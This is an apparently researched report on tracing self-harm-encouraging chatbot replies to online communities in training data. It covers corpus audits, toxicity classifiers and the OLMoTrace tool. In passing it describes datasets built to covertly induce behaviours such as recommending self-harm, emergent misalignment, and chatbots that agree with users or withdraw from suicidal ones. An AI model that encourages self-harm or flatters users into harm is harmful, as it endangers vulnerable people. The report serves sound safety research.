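# Tracing self-harm-encouraging chatbot replies to online communities in pretraining data

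## What it means to say that a reply came from a forum

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are trained on very large collections of writing and produce text piece by piece. Some chatbot replies have approved of, romanticised or assisted suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. A common explanation for this self-harm encouragement is that the models learned it from online communities whose members encourage one another in the same behaviour.

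The psychiatrist Allen Frances, who chaired the DSM-IV task force, and a student co-author make a version of this argument in *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). They write that chatbots are full of harmful advice on eating disorders, point to the Reddit posts and diet-industry advertising in the training text, and want that text "decontaminated". They also blame commercial design that puts engagement first and makes chatbots agree with their users. Amanda Raffoul, a researcher on eating-disorder prevention, made a looser version of the argument in remarks reported by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. She said that AI tools train on text from across the internet, so their answers reflect the harmful biases found there.

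Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Food Noise & False Safety* that web-scale training text may include community posts that normalise disordered eating, and that models may therefore present harmful behaviour as ordinary nutritional advice. Their experiment did not examine training text. They built 11,712 prompts from templates, varying what the imagined user disclosed and requested, and tested them on three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). A clinician who reviewed a sample judged up to about 30% of replies to neutral requests unsafe, and 68.2% in riskier contexts. These figures measure how the models respond to different prompts, so they cannot identify which part of the training produced those responses.

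Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) report in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that C4, a popular collection of web pages for training language models, contained text from a website that encourages suicide. They suggest that a chatbot tuned to follow instructions might draw on such pages when a user brings up suicide. They also say that a model can give harmful replies without having trained on any one problematic text. Both claims are plausible, but they tested neither.

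### The communities

Pro-eating-disorder communities are often called "pro-ana" (for anorexia) and "pro-mia" (for bulimia). According to *The Dangers of Pro-Ana and Pro-Mia*, a guide from the British eating-disorder charity Beat, their material promotes the behaviour and outlook of the illness and often presents them as a lifestyle choice. Many people who post it are ill themselves, and the same profile may include posts that admit how destructive the illness is or express a wish to recover. Part of the appeal is that people feel understood in these communities. Beat still regards the material as dangerous to anyone who is already ill or vulnerable.

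Pro-suicide communities contain a similar mixture. UnHerd (2025) describes an online group from the early 1990s where members found emotional support, but also discussion that could help someone act on suicidal thoughts. Some people defended the group as a place to talk candidly about a taboo subject, while others condemned it, and the same dispute continued over later forums.

Many forums about suicide do not encourage it. Reddit's SuicideWatch is a strictly moderated community where peers support people in distress. *LLUMI* (2026) collected more than 310,000 pairs of posts and comments from it, along with members' votes, to train models that help people write more supportive replies. A keyword search for suicide in a training corpus would group this community with pro-suicide forums.

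Toxicity scores do not separate the communities well either. Common toxicity classifiers respond mainly to insults, hate and sexual or violent language, but encouragement to self-harm can be warm and polite. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, gathered 2.6 million tweets about dieting and body image and sorted the users into six communities by who retweeted whom. A toxicity classifier gave the highest scores to the community that criticises diet culture and opposes the glorification of eating disorders.

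### How forum text reaches a chatbot

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. Developers assemble a corpus, a very large body of text mostly from web pages, and the model learns to predict the next piece of text across all of it. Henderson and colleagues point out that nobody can vet such a corpus by hand, so developers depend on bulk methods such as automatic filters. A subcorpus is an identifiable part of a corpus, such as every page from one forum or every page that a classifier has sorted under "health". Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in a plausible way and generally does not decline a request.

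Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually train on example answers first and then on ratings or comparisons of answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses 2.1 million example answers and then 150,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, following the recipe for the open model Olmo 3. Henderson and colleagues note that a model trained to follow instructions better also follows harmful ones better, and may output pretraining material that was hard to extract from the base model.

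Traces of pretraining text mostly survive post-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares pairs of small OLMo 2 models in which only one model trained on certain documents. Both models then went through identical post-training. About nine tenths of the measured difference between them remained, although the set of documents that showed it most clearly had partly changed. This difference is a faint statistical sign that a model trained on a document. The experiment did not measure a community's attitudes, which might persist more or less strongly.

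A harmful behaviour can also first appear in post-training. *Probe Based Data Attribution*, from the company Goodfire, describes one that emerged in OLMo 2 while the model was learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers ranked the pairs with several attribution methods, removed or reversed the 30,000 highest-ranked ones, and ran that stage of training again. Anyone who blames a forum in the pretraining corpus therefore has to consider the post-training data as well.

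### Three meanings of "came from"

Someone who says that a reply came from a forum may mean that the forum's text was in the model's training data, that the reply repeats or resembles that text, or that the model would have replied differently without it. This report calls these presence, resemblance and dependence, and they do not always occur together. In an invented example, a member of a home-cooking forum advises letting pancake batter rest for half an hour, and a chatbot later gives a user the same tip.

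A reply came from a forum in the sense of presence if the forum's pages were in the pretraining corpus. Anyone with access to the corpus can check this, and the answer is the same for every reply the chatbot gives, whatever its topic.

Resemblance holds if the tip matches the member's post in wording or content, even if the model never trained on the forum. The member may have copied the advice from a cookbook that was in the training data. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term corroborative attribution for this kind of match. Under its definition, the matching source can be any document, inside or outside the training data. The match depends only on the two texts, so it would still hold if a different model had produced the same reply.

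A reply depends on the forum if a model trained without the forum would have answered differently. The same paper's term for this is contributive attribution. Suppose that hundreds of cookbooks and food blogs also recommend resting the batter. A model trained without the forum would then give the same tip, so the reply doesn't depend on the forum, even though the forum was in the corpus and one of its posts matches the reply. A reply can also depend on the forum without resembling any of its posts. Suppose nobody on the forum ever mentions pancakes, but members answer nearly every question by recommending that people prepare the dish a day ahead. A model trained on their posts might tell the user to make the batter the night before, while a model trained without them would not.

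The words "differently" and "without" in this last meaning are both ambiguous. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* separates testing whether an output's exact words would change from testing whether its claims would change. For self-harm, the relevant test is whether the reply would still encourage it, because a model trained without a forum could encourage self-harm just as much in different words. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing a document, giving it slightly more or less weight, and replacing one mixture of sources with another, and warns that an estimate for one of these changes does not carry over to the others. For example, a model might still give a tip if a baking magazine replaced the cooking forum in the corpus, but not if the forum were simply deleted.

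*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives dependence a precise form for a single document x. Researchers train many models, each on a random sample of the corpus. Some samples, S, contain x, and others, S′, do not. If A(S) is the model that results from training on S, and M measures how well a model performs on x, then

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)]

where E stands for the average over samples and over the randomness of training. A large difference means that models do well on x because they trained on it. The averaging is necessary because two training runs on the same text can end in somewhat different models. For the question about forums, a whole subcorpus would take the place of x, and M would become the share of replies that encourage self-harm across a fixed set of prompts. The change of M matters a good deal, since a model might lose the ability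 to reproduce a forum's posts and go on encouraging self-harm at the same rate.

Contrary to what critics expect, training on posts from a peer-support community might make a model less likely to encourage self-harm. If so, deleting every page about suicide from the training data would make the model's replies worse.

A reply can depend on training text it does not resemble, and not only in the pancake case. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for small post-training datasets that read like ordinary training material but produce an unwanted behaviour in a model trained on them. They collected 6,575 such datasets across eight behaviours, one of which is recommending self-harm. They then asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 of the datasets. The researchers were right in 63%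 of trials, where guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model was right in 86%. A search for training text that resembles a harmful reply can therefore miss the text responsible. Because Ye and colleagues looked for such datasets deliberately and worked with post-training data, their result does not show how often such side effects arise by accident or whether they arise in pretraining.

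### The nearest existing studies

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have traced a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm to a named online community, or to have retrained a model without such a community's posts.

Chu and colleagues come closest. They fine-tuned (trained further) a separate copy of the Llama-3 model on up to 10,000 tweets from each of the six communities they studied, mixed with 52,000 general examples of following instructions. They then gave each copy questions from an eating-disorder screening questionnaire. Only one criterion had a numerical score, with higher scores meaning greater risk. On it, the copy trained on the pro-eating-disorder community scored 45.0, and the copy trained on that community's critics scored 13.3. A model can evidently take on a community's attitudes from its posts. But the training examples asked for tweets in the community's voice,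 and they were concentrated at the end of training. In pretraining, the same posts would be a tiny fraction of the corpus, and post-training would follow. Chu and colleagues also did not remove the community's text from a model already trained on it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) worked back from behaviour to web pages, though for a different harm. They studied emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow bad examples, such as subtly harmful medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. They located patterns of internal activity that cause this and ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated those patterns. The top documents included stories about villains and accounts of domination. Further training on those human-written documents did not reliably produce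 misalignment. The highest rate was 4.58%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same material produced a rate of 10.42%, with few incoherent answers. Pages on a fitting theme were therefore not enough to produce the behaviour, at least in that format and at that stage of training. The documents came from an open corpus that stood in for the models' undisclosed training data, and the team lacked the computing resources to test adding or removing such pages during pretraining.

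Other work addresses only part of the question. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) analyses harmful content in web corpora but leaves training a model on the filtered text to future work. *Explaining Undesirable Model Behavior* presents influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an output, as a way to trace harmful replies to their sources, but its example concerns propaganda and distorted history. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and found that risky replies arose mainly because the models overlooked the disclosure or refused to engage. They looked for the reasons in the trained models' internal activity, not in the training data.

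In Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, Nick Judd, Alexandre Vaz and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play clients who disclosed suicide risk to OLMo-2-32b. Only 14% of the model's 829 replies invited the person to keep talking, which is a failure of support rather than encouragement of self-harm. The team chose this model partly because its training data is public, and left the search for a cause to others.

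## Audits of web corpora for harmful communities

Checking whether a community's text appears in a corpus requires only the corpus and a record of where each document came from. Early corpora often lacked that record. For example, OpenAI collected about eight million documents for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, by following links that Reddit users had posted, but the collection doesn't include the documents' web addresses. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) therefore worked mainly with OpenWebText, an open copy that other researchers had built in a similar way, which includes each page's address.

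They looked up each address in public archives of Reddit posts to find the subreddits (Reddit's topic communities) where someone had shared it. They then compared those subreddits with a list of subreddits Reddit had banned or quarantined (hidden behind a warning). At least 212,000 documents, about 3% of the corpus, came from links posted in banned or quarantined subreddits. To extend the result to GPT-2's own data, they searched for near-identical documents in that data and the corpus, and found at least 2.3 million. Users had shared at least 63,000 of these in banned or quarantined subreddits, including at least 40,000 in one quarantined political subreddit.

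All these counts are lower bounds. The Reddit archives and the list of banned subreddits were incomplete, so some links went unrecognised. The GPT-2 figures also leave out the documents, about seven in ten, that had no close match in the open copy.

The counts cover pages that members linked to, and the most common sources were news sites. They do not cover the members' own posts, which people usually mean when they blame a forum for a chatbot's reply. Gehman and colleagues single out political and white-nationalist communities. In 2018, Reddit also banned subreddits that promoted eating disorders, so the same method could count the pages that their members shared.

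### The share of pages that promote self-harm

*Towards Safer Pretraining*, a paper from a team at Microsoft, classifies web pages by their content, regardless of who wrote or shared them. It defines five classes of harm, including "self-inflicted harm", and labels each page safe, topical or toxic in each class. A safe page is unrelated to the harm, a topical page discusses it without promoting it, as clinical guidelines on eating disorders do, and a toxic page promotes it. "Toxic" is much broader here than in common toxicity classifiers. For self-inflicted harm, the definition of a toxic page includes pro-anorexia communities, the romanticising of suicide methods and instructions for substance abuse. Apart from substance abuse, this definition is close to self-harm encouragement.

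The team wrote a detailed labelling prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran it on three million web pages. One million came from Common Crawl, a large public web archive, and one million each from C4 and FineWeb, two filtered corpora made from that archive.

| Corpus | Toxic, self-inflicted harm | Topical, self-inflicted harm | Toxic, all five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.9% | 0.4% | 4.1% |
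| C4 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | 1.6% | 1.3% | 3.9% |

FineWeb has the highest share of toxic pages about self-inflicted harm, even though it is filtered. This may be because its filters remove shopping sites and pages with sexual or hateful keywords, so pages about dieting make up a larger part of what remains. But C4 went through similar filtering and has the lowest share, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

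Extreme dieting and suicidal ideation together make up 91% of the toxic pages in this class, so substance abuse is probably a small part of it. The paper does not give separate figures for dieting and suicidal ideation. "Suicidal ideation" is also an ambiguous heading, because people can describe their own suicidal thoughts without encouraging anyone else.

The figures also don't show how many of the pages came from forums. The paper's example of a toxic page in this class is from a household-advice website. Harmful material about eating can evidently enter a corpus from sites that wouldn't be listed as harmful communities, so a model trained without the forums would still be trained on some of it.

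### How accurate the labels are

Two specialists labelled 491 pages by hand as a test of the prompt. For toxic pages about self-inflicted harm, its precision was 0.59, meaning that 59% of the pages it labelled toxic really were. Its recall was 0.83, meaning that it found 83% of the pages that the specialists considered toxic. If both figures held across FineWeb, the true share would be

1.6% × 0.59 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 1.1%

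The same correction gives about 0.6% for Common Crawl and 0.3% for C4.

However, the test set contained only 12 toxic pages of this class. The published scores are consistent with the prompt finding ten of them, missing two and wrongly flagging seven other pages. With so few pages, a 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 0.36 to 0.78.

The team's choice of test pages adds further uncertainty. They first ran a broader prompt over a million Common Crawl pages and kept the roughly 50,000 that seemed to touch on any of the harms. They then drew a sample stratified by topic, so that every kind of harm was represented, and added some unrelated pages. This is a sensible way to compare classifiers, but precision depends on the mixture of pages. A corpus contains a far larger share of ordinary pages than this test set, and the prompt being tested may rarely flag those by mistake.

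If the prompt almost never flags non-toxic pages, nearly every page it flagged in FineWeb would be toxic, and the true share would be about 1.9%, allowing for the toxic pages it missed. If it wrongly flags non-toxic pages as often as it did in the test (7 in 479, or about 1.5%), almost all the flagged pages in FineWeb would be mistakes, and the true share would be about 0.2%. In Common Crawl and C4, the prompt flagged fewer than 1.5% of pages in total, so its error rate there must be lower than in the test. How much lower is unknown, so the 1.1% is only a rough estimate.

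The recall figure may be too high as well, because the test set could not include any harmful page that the broader prompt missed. The team had checked that prompt on about 200 pages from search engines and found no misses, but pages that rank well in a search may be easier to recognise than an obscure forum thread.

### Completing passages from harmful pages

The same team also tested how base models continue text from such pages. They split each of 10,376 passages from the labelled pages at the point where a harmful continuation seemed most likely. Six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families continued the openings, and the team used the labelling prompt to judge the results. Across all five classes, about 27% of the results were toxic.

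For self-inflicted harm, 14.8% of the results were toxic when the opening was not toxic, and 2.5% were toxic when the opening was labelled safe. Both rates were the highest of any class. The rate was 72% when the opening was toxic, but that figure partly reflects the opening because the evaluation prompt covered both the opening and the continuation.

Base models can therefore turn a neutral passage about self-harm into a harmful one, at least when researchers choose the openings for that purpose. The rates depend on a labelling prompt that made many mistakes in this class. The experiment included no model trained without the harmful pages, so it cannot show where the models learned to write such continuations. The results may not carry over to chatbots, which have been through post-training and whose users mostly ask questions instead of supplying half a passage from a web page.

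### Why toxicity scores miss kind encouragement

Many audits use a ready-made toxicity classifier, which takes less compute to run than a long prompt. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool whose developers trained it on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its other scores cover profanity, insults, threats, sexual content, flirtation and attacks on identity. It defines a threat as an intention to hurt a person or group, and no score covers encouraging readers to hurt themselves. A message that welcomes a newcomer to a pro-anorexia group and praises their determination makes people more likely to stay, and would probably score low on all of these measures.

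By this measure, 2.1% of OpenWebText and 4.3% of GPT-2's training data were toxic. These percentages are very weak evidence of how much of the text encourages self-harm. In the test for *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Perspective API found 51% of the pages that specialists had labelled toxic in any class, while the team's own prompt found 79%. The paper does not compare the two separately on self-inflicted harm.

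Chu and colleagues found that a classifier scored the critics of pro-eating-disorder content highest. Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, attribute those scores to the critics' swearing and insults aimed at the pro-anorexia community. Members of that community use coded language or present their material as wellness advice. The two papers share authors and apparently the same collection of tweets, so neither independently confirms the other.

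Lerman and colleagues also found that in eating-disorder communities on Twitter, original posts expressed more sadness, fear and anger, while replies expressed more joy and love. This was true of both pro-anorexia communities and their critics. On Reddit, *Leveraging Machine Learning to Identify Gendered Stereotypes and Body Image Concerns* (2024) found a mostly caring tone in comments on support forums such as SuicideWatch. Warm replies are common both in communities that support recovery and in those that promote anorexia, so to tell them apart, a classifier has to identify what the writer is encouraging the reader to do.

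Some researchers limit what they infer from toxicity scores. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online advice about abuse through technology, uses Perspective API to detect harmful language but not to judge a writer's intent or how supportive a thread is. Developers who filter a corpus by toxicity score might remove pages that criticize the encouragement of self-harm and keep pages that encourage it. Measuring the effect on a model would require retraining tests.

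### Counts by domain and by forum

To estimate the effect of the pro-suicide website that Henderson and colleagues reported in C4, researchers need to know roughly how many of its pages the corpus contains. They can count pages from a website in any corpus that keeps web addresses. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) ranked the websites in C4 by how much text each contributed. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted documents and tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) by domain in several corpora. In RedPajama, one of those corpora, a single archive of scientific papers supplied more than 12% of the documents.

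C4 draws on a much wider range of sites. Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources* describes how journalists first obtained a list of C4's 1,000 largest domains and found that these held only 8% of its tokens. They then obtained the full list of 15.7 million domains and used data from an analytics firm to categorise about two thirds of them. They could not categorise the rest, often because the sites were no longer accessible. These uncategorised sites probably include small forums that have since closed. The journalists also built a public search tool that let readers look up a forum by its domain.

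As of December 2026, no published audit appears to report how many pages or tokens any pro-suicide or pro-eating-disorder forum contributed to a pretraining corpus.

Some audits count types of page instead. *Organize the Web* (2025) found that comment sections made up 8.3% of a web corpus and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. Both figures changed with the filter that developers used to select high-quality text. The FineWeb-Edu filter, which favours educational pages, reduced comment sections to 4.4%, while a filter from the DCLM project raised them to 12.4% and question-and-answer forums to 2.6%. These categories do not distinguish harmful forums from other forums.

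Researchers can easily count posts by forum when they build a corpus from forums. *Testimole-Conversational* (2026), an Italian collection for training language models, contains 468 million forum posts, and its largest source, a technology forum, supplies about 15% of the forum section. In a general web corpus, researchers have to search for a forum's pages. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a full-text index of more than 1.5 terabytes of web pages in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. Most searches take milliseconds, and each result includes the page's address. They searched for slurs, obscenities and misinformation, but not for material about self-harm.

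Altemir Marinas and colleagues argue that small samples can miss rare clusters of harmful pages. A forum is such a cluster. Common Crawl's October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. If 10,000 of them came from one forum, a random sample of one million pages would include about five from that forum. An audit of that size can estimate how common harmful pages are overall, but it reveals almost nothing about a single forum.

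Another approach is to count characteristic words. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) identifies frequent tokens in samples of a corpus and uses evidence from the web to link them to kinds of unwanted content. Researchers could count the slang of pro-eating-disorder communities in a similar way. But critics and clinicians use some of the same words, and Lerman and colleagues note that the communities keep changing their vocabulary to avoid moderation.

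### How forum pages enter or miss a crawl

A forum's pages can enter a web corpus only if a crawler, a program that finds pages by following links, downloads them. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its crawler generally takes a random selection of pages from each site. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) adds that the crawler prioritizes domains that many other sites link to. An obscure forum may therefore have few or no pages in Common Crawl's archive, while a notorious one may have more because journalists and critics link to it.

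Login walls also keep some content out of web crawls, because a crawler without an account can reach only public pages. If a forum keeps its most extreme discussions in a members-only section, a corpus may contain only its milder public pages. However, corpora can also include text from sources other than crawls. Gehman and colleagues note that banned subreddits, which are no longer accessible on Reddit, remain available in downloadable archives of Reddit data.

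Site owners can also refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a file stating which crawlers may visit and which pages they may download. Common Crawl's crawler obeys it. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Facebook and the *New York Times* block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Some owners now use technical defences instead of robots.txt, and Common Crawl has reported concern about how these treat archive crawlers like its own. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) suggests that uneven blocking may shift training data towards low-quality or polarised content. The study covers news media, but health content could shift in a similar way. If medical publishers blocked crawlers and forums did not, forum posts would make up a larger share of the remaining text about eating disorders.

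Developers then filter the crawled pages, often with blocklists of web addresses. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how domain blocklists and lists of toxic words were used to build C4. A domain blocklist removes all of a forum's pages, but only if the forum is on the list. The Mozilla Foundation found that the filters behind popular versions of Common Crawl often target pornography and leftover menu text but leave in many other kinds of harmful content. A politely written pro-anorexia forum could easily pass through them.

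Blocklists also miss text that arrives by another route. OpenAI excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and offensive subreddits when it built GPT-2's training set, but Gehman and colleagues still found tens of thousands of documents in the set that users had shared in banned or quarantined subreddits. Some of those subreddits may not have been on OpenAI's list, and users may have posted the same links elsewhere on Reddit. Blocking a forum's domain also does not remove copies of its threads on other websites, and a count by domain attributes those copies to the other sites. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports that over half the documents in several large training collections have at least one duplicate.

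Whether a corpus contains a forum also depends on when the web was crawled. C4 comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot, whereas one dataset that Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed draws on 95. A forum that closed or blocked crawlers last year may still be in older snapshots. Content can also remain after a removal request. The *New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in 2023, but PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that a later investigation found many of them still in the archives. A forum's absence from the latest crawl is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot never trained on it. If the developer keeps the corpus private, outsiders can establish only that the forum's pages were available to crawlers at the time.

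## Matching a reply's wording to training text

An audit can show that a corpus contains a forum's pages, but it doesn't connect those pages to any particular reply. Researchers can test for resemblance by searching the corpus for passages that use the same words as a reply. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released a tool for this in April 2025. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first system to search a model's full training data, trillions of tokens, while the user waits.

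### How OLMoTrace finds a match

Ai2 first built an index of the training data called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that runs from that position to the end. All the places where "let the batter rest" appears are therefore next to each other in the list. A computer can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, which takes about 40 steps for trillions of tokens. The index stores only the positions, and the software reads the text at each one when needed.

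When a user asks for a trace, OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch, or span, may not run past the end of a sentence or line, start or stop in the middle of a word, or lie inside a longer match. A reply of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 possible spans. The tool's lead developer estimates in *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) that checking them one by one would take about 20 minutes.

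OLMoTrace avoids this by running one search from each starting point in the reply. Each search takes the text from that point to the end of the reply and finds where it would fall in the sorted list. The full text almost never occurs in the corpus, but one of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with it, so comparing the text with both entries gives the longest match from that starting point. The searches can run at the same time.

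To leave out ordinary phrases, the tool keeps only a few spans, equal in number to 5% of the reply's tokens. For a reply of 458 tokens, that is 23 spans. It chooses those with the lowest value of

P(span) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

where p(t) is the share of all tokens in the training data that are token t. Longer spans and rarer words both lower the product. Ten tokens that each make up a thousandth of the corpus give 10⁻³⁰, while five tokens that each make up a ten-millionth give 10⁻³⁵, so the shorter span of rare words ranks ahead. Ai2 first tried keeping the longest spans, but these led to less relevant documents.

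For each remaining span, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents that contain it, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans into a single highlight. It then ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the reply together as the query. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rarer words more weight.

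The user sees the reply with the spans highlighted, next to a panel of excerpts from the documents. Stronger colours mark the spans and documents that score higher. Clicking a span narrows the panel to documents that contain it, and opening a document shows more of the surrounding text. The user can also find the original web address of most pretraining documents, so anyone investigating a forum could check whether a matching passage came from it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the tool could also make it easier to expose toxic material in the training data.

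### Scale, relevance and coverage

The index for OLMo 2 32B Instruct covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. More than 99% of the tokens come from pretraining data, and 1.6 billion come from post-training data. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the spans and retrieving the documents averaged 4.46 seconds per reply.

Liu and colleagues also asked a human specialist to rate the top five documents for each of these conversations from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). They then switched to ratings by GPT-4o and used those to adjust the tool's settings. In the table, a document counts as relevant if it scored 2 or 3.

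| Settings and rater | Average rating, first document | Average rating, top five | Relevant, first document | Relevant, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early settings, specialist | 1.90 | 1.43 | 63.0% | 46.2% |
| Early settings, GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 | 62.2% | 47.0% |
| Final settings, GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 | 63.3% | 55.1% |

Even with the final settings, almost half of the top five documents were not relevant. The specialist did not rate the final version, and the team apparently tuned the settings on the same conversations it used to report the results, so the last row may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The ratings also measure only whether a document is on the right topic, so a clinical page about bulimia and a thread on a pro-mia forum could both receive a 3 for a reply about bulimia.

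In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes a less successful trace. He asked Olmo 3 32B Think for a conference biography of himself and received one with several false statements. OLMoTrace matched stock biographical phrases, and none of the documents it displayed was related to him.

At its launch, OLMoTrace covered three models: OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the tool also works with the Olmo 3 family, whose pretraining mix contains about 5.9 trillion tokens. Ai2 released another suite of fully open models, Olmicro, in November 2026, but did not mention OLMoTrace in the announcement.

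The method would work for any model, but building the index requires the full training data, which the developers of the leading commercial chatbots do not publish. Outsiders can search public web archives instead. Infini-gram mini, for example, is a compressed index of 46 terabytes of text, including Common Crawl's archives from the first three months of 2025. Storing the older, larger kind of index for all of Common Crawl would cost about $560,000 a month. A match in a public archive doesn't show that a particular chatbot trained on the page.

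Nobody appears to have published an OLMoTrace analysis of replies that encourage self-harm. Researchers could use OLMoTrace on the unsupportive replies that OLMo-2-32b gave in Sentio University's role-play study.

### Two wording habits and their sources

Matching is most convincing when a phrase is specific and has few possible sources. OLMo 2 13B gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. Liu (2025), in *Going beyond open data*, reports that OLMoTrace found the false cutoff in post-training examples. Web pages collected by December 2022 could hardly have contained it, so the post-training examples are a likely source. Ai2 then removed such dates from the 32B model's post-training data. Liu does not say whether this stopped the error, which would have further tested the explanation.

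A vaguer habit is harder to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and a bigger increase followed with GPT-5.4.

Anyone who compared these replies with web text would have found many possible sources, because fantasy novels, game forums, fan fiction and folklore sites all mention goblins. The training data probably includes some of each. The models presumably learned the word from such text, but that does not explain why they started using it so much more often.

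OpenAI found the likely explanation in post-training. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

The company then examined the reward for the Nerdy style, a score that steers training towards certain outputs. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other outputs for the same task. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. Many of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 also mentioned the creatures, so the habit could pass from one model to the next.

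Users noticed the goblins, but they could not check this explanation because OpenAI keeps the usage logs, reward scores and post-training data private. The company also does not report retraining the same model with and without the reward to compare the results.

Self-harm encouragement is very different from a harmless verbal habit, but it could have similarly mixed origins. A chatbot might learn a pro-ana community's vocabulary from its posts, and use it approvingly because post-training rewarded agreeing with users. A search for matching words would find the posts but miss the effect of post-training.

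### Matches that do not show dependence

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a retrieved document as a cause of the reply. Hanna Hajishirzi, who directs language research at Ai2, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

The intuition is weakest for common phrases. The lead developer gives the example of a reply about the singer Celine Dion's charity work that partly matches a sentence about somebody else. *InfiniSearch* (2026), which presents a different search method, gives a medical example in which OLMoTrace found a list of symptoms word for word, but in documents about very different causes. Replies about disordered eating also list symptoms, and articles about unrelated illnesses may contain the same lists.

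A highlighted passage can also be longer than any actual match. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that when OLMoTrace merges overlapping spans, the combined passage may not appear in full anywhere in the corpus. A user could mistake it for a long quotation. The paper's own tool, SimpleTrace, can also search for the entire output. A long reply that matched a single document from beginning to end would be strong evidence that the model had memorised the text.

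A document that matches the reply might not be the original source, because copies and quotations of the same text would match equally well. Liu and colleagues note that many documents occur more than ten times in the pretraining data. A forum post may also repeat a song lyric or a passage from another forum, and a news article may quote the post to condemn it.

OLMoTrace shows at most ten documents per span, so it can easily miss the relevant page. If a phrase appeared on 200 pages and two of them came from a forum, a reader would have only about a 10% chance of seeing either one. Removing duplicates before training doesn't solve the problem, because the lead developer's tool for Olmo 3 keeps one copy of a repeated passage, and that copy may be on a website that took it from somewhere else.

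Counting how often a phrase occurs across the whole corpus, and where, would give better evidence. A distinctive phrase that occurs 50 times, always on the same forum, points to that forum much more clearly than a phrase found on hundreds of sites. Infini-gram, the search engine behind OLMoTrace, can count phrases and retrieve the documents that contain them. But even a phrase unique to one forum would show only where the model probably learned the wording. The model might have encouraged self-harm without that forum's text.

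### Dependence without a match

The absence of a match is also weak evidence, because small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming some of the variables and functions. Each changed name breaks a word-for-word match into short fragments that many other documents share.

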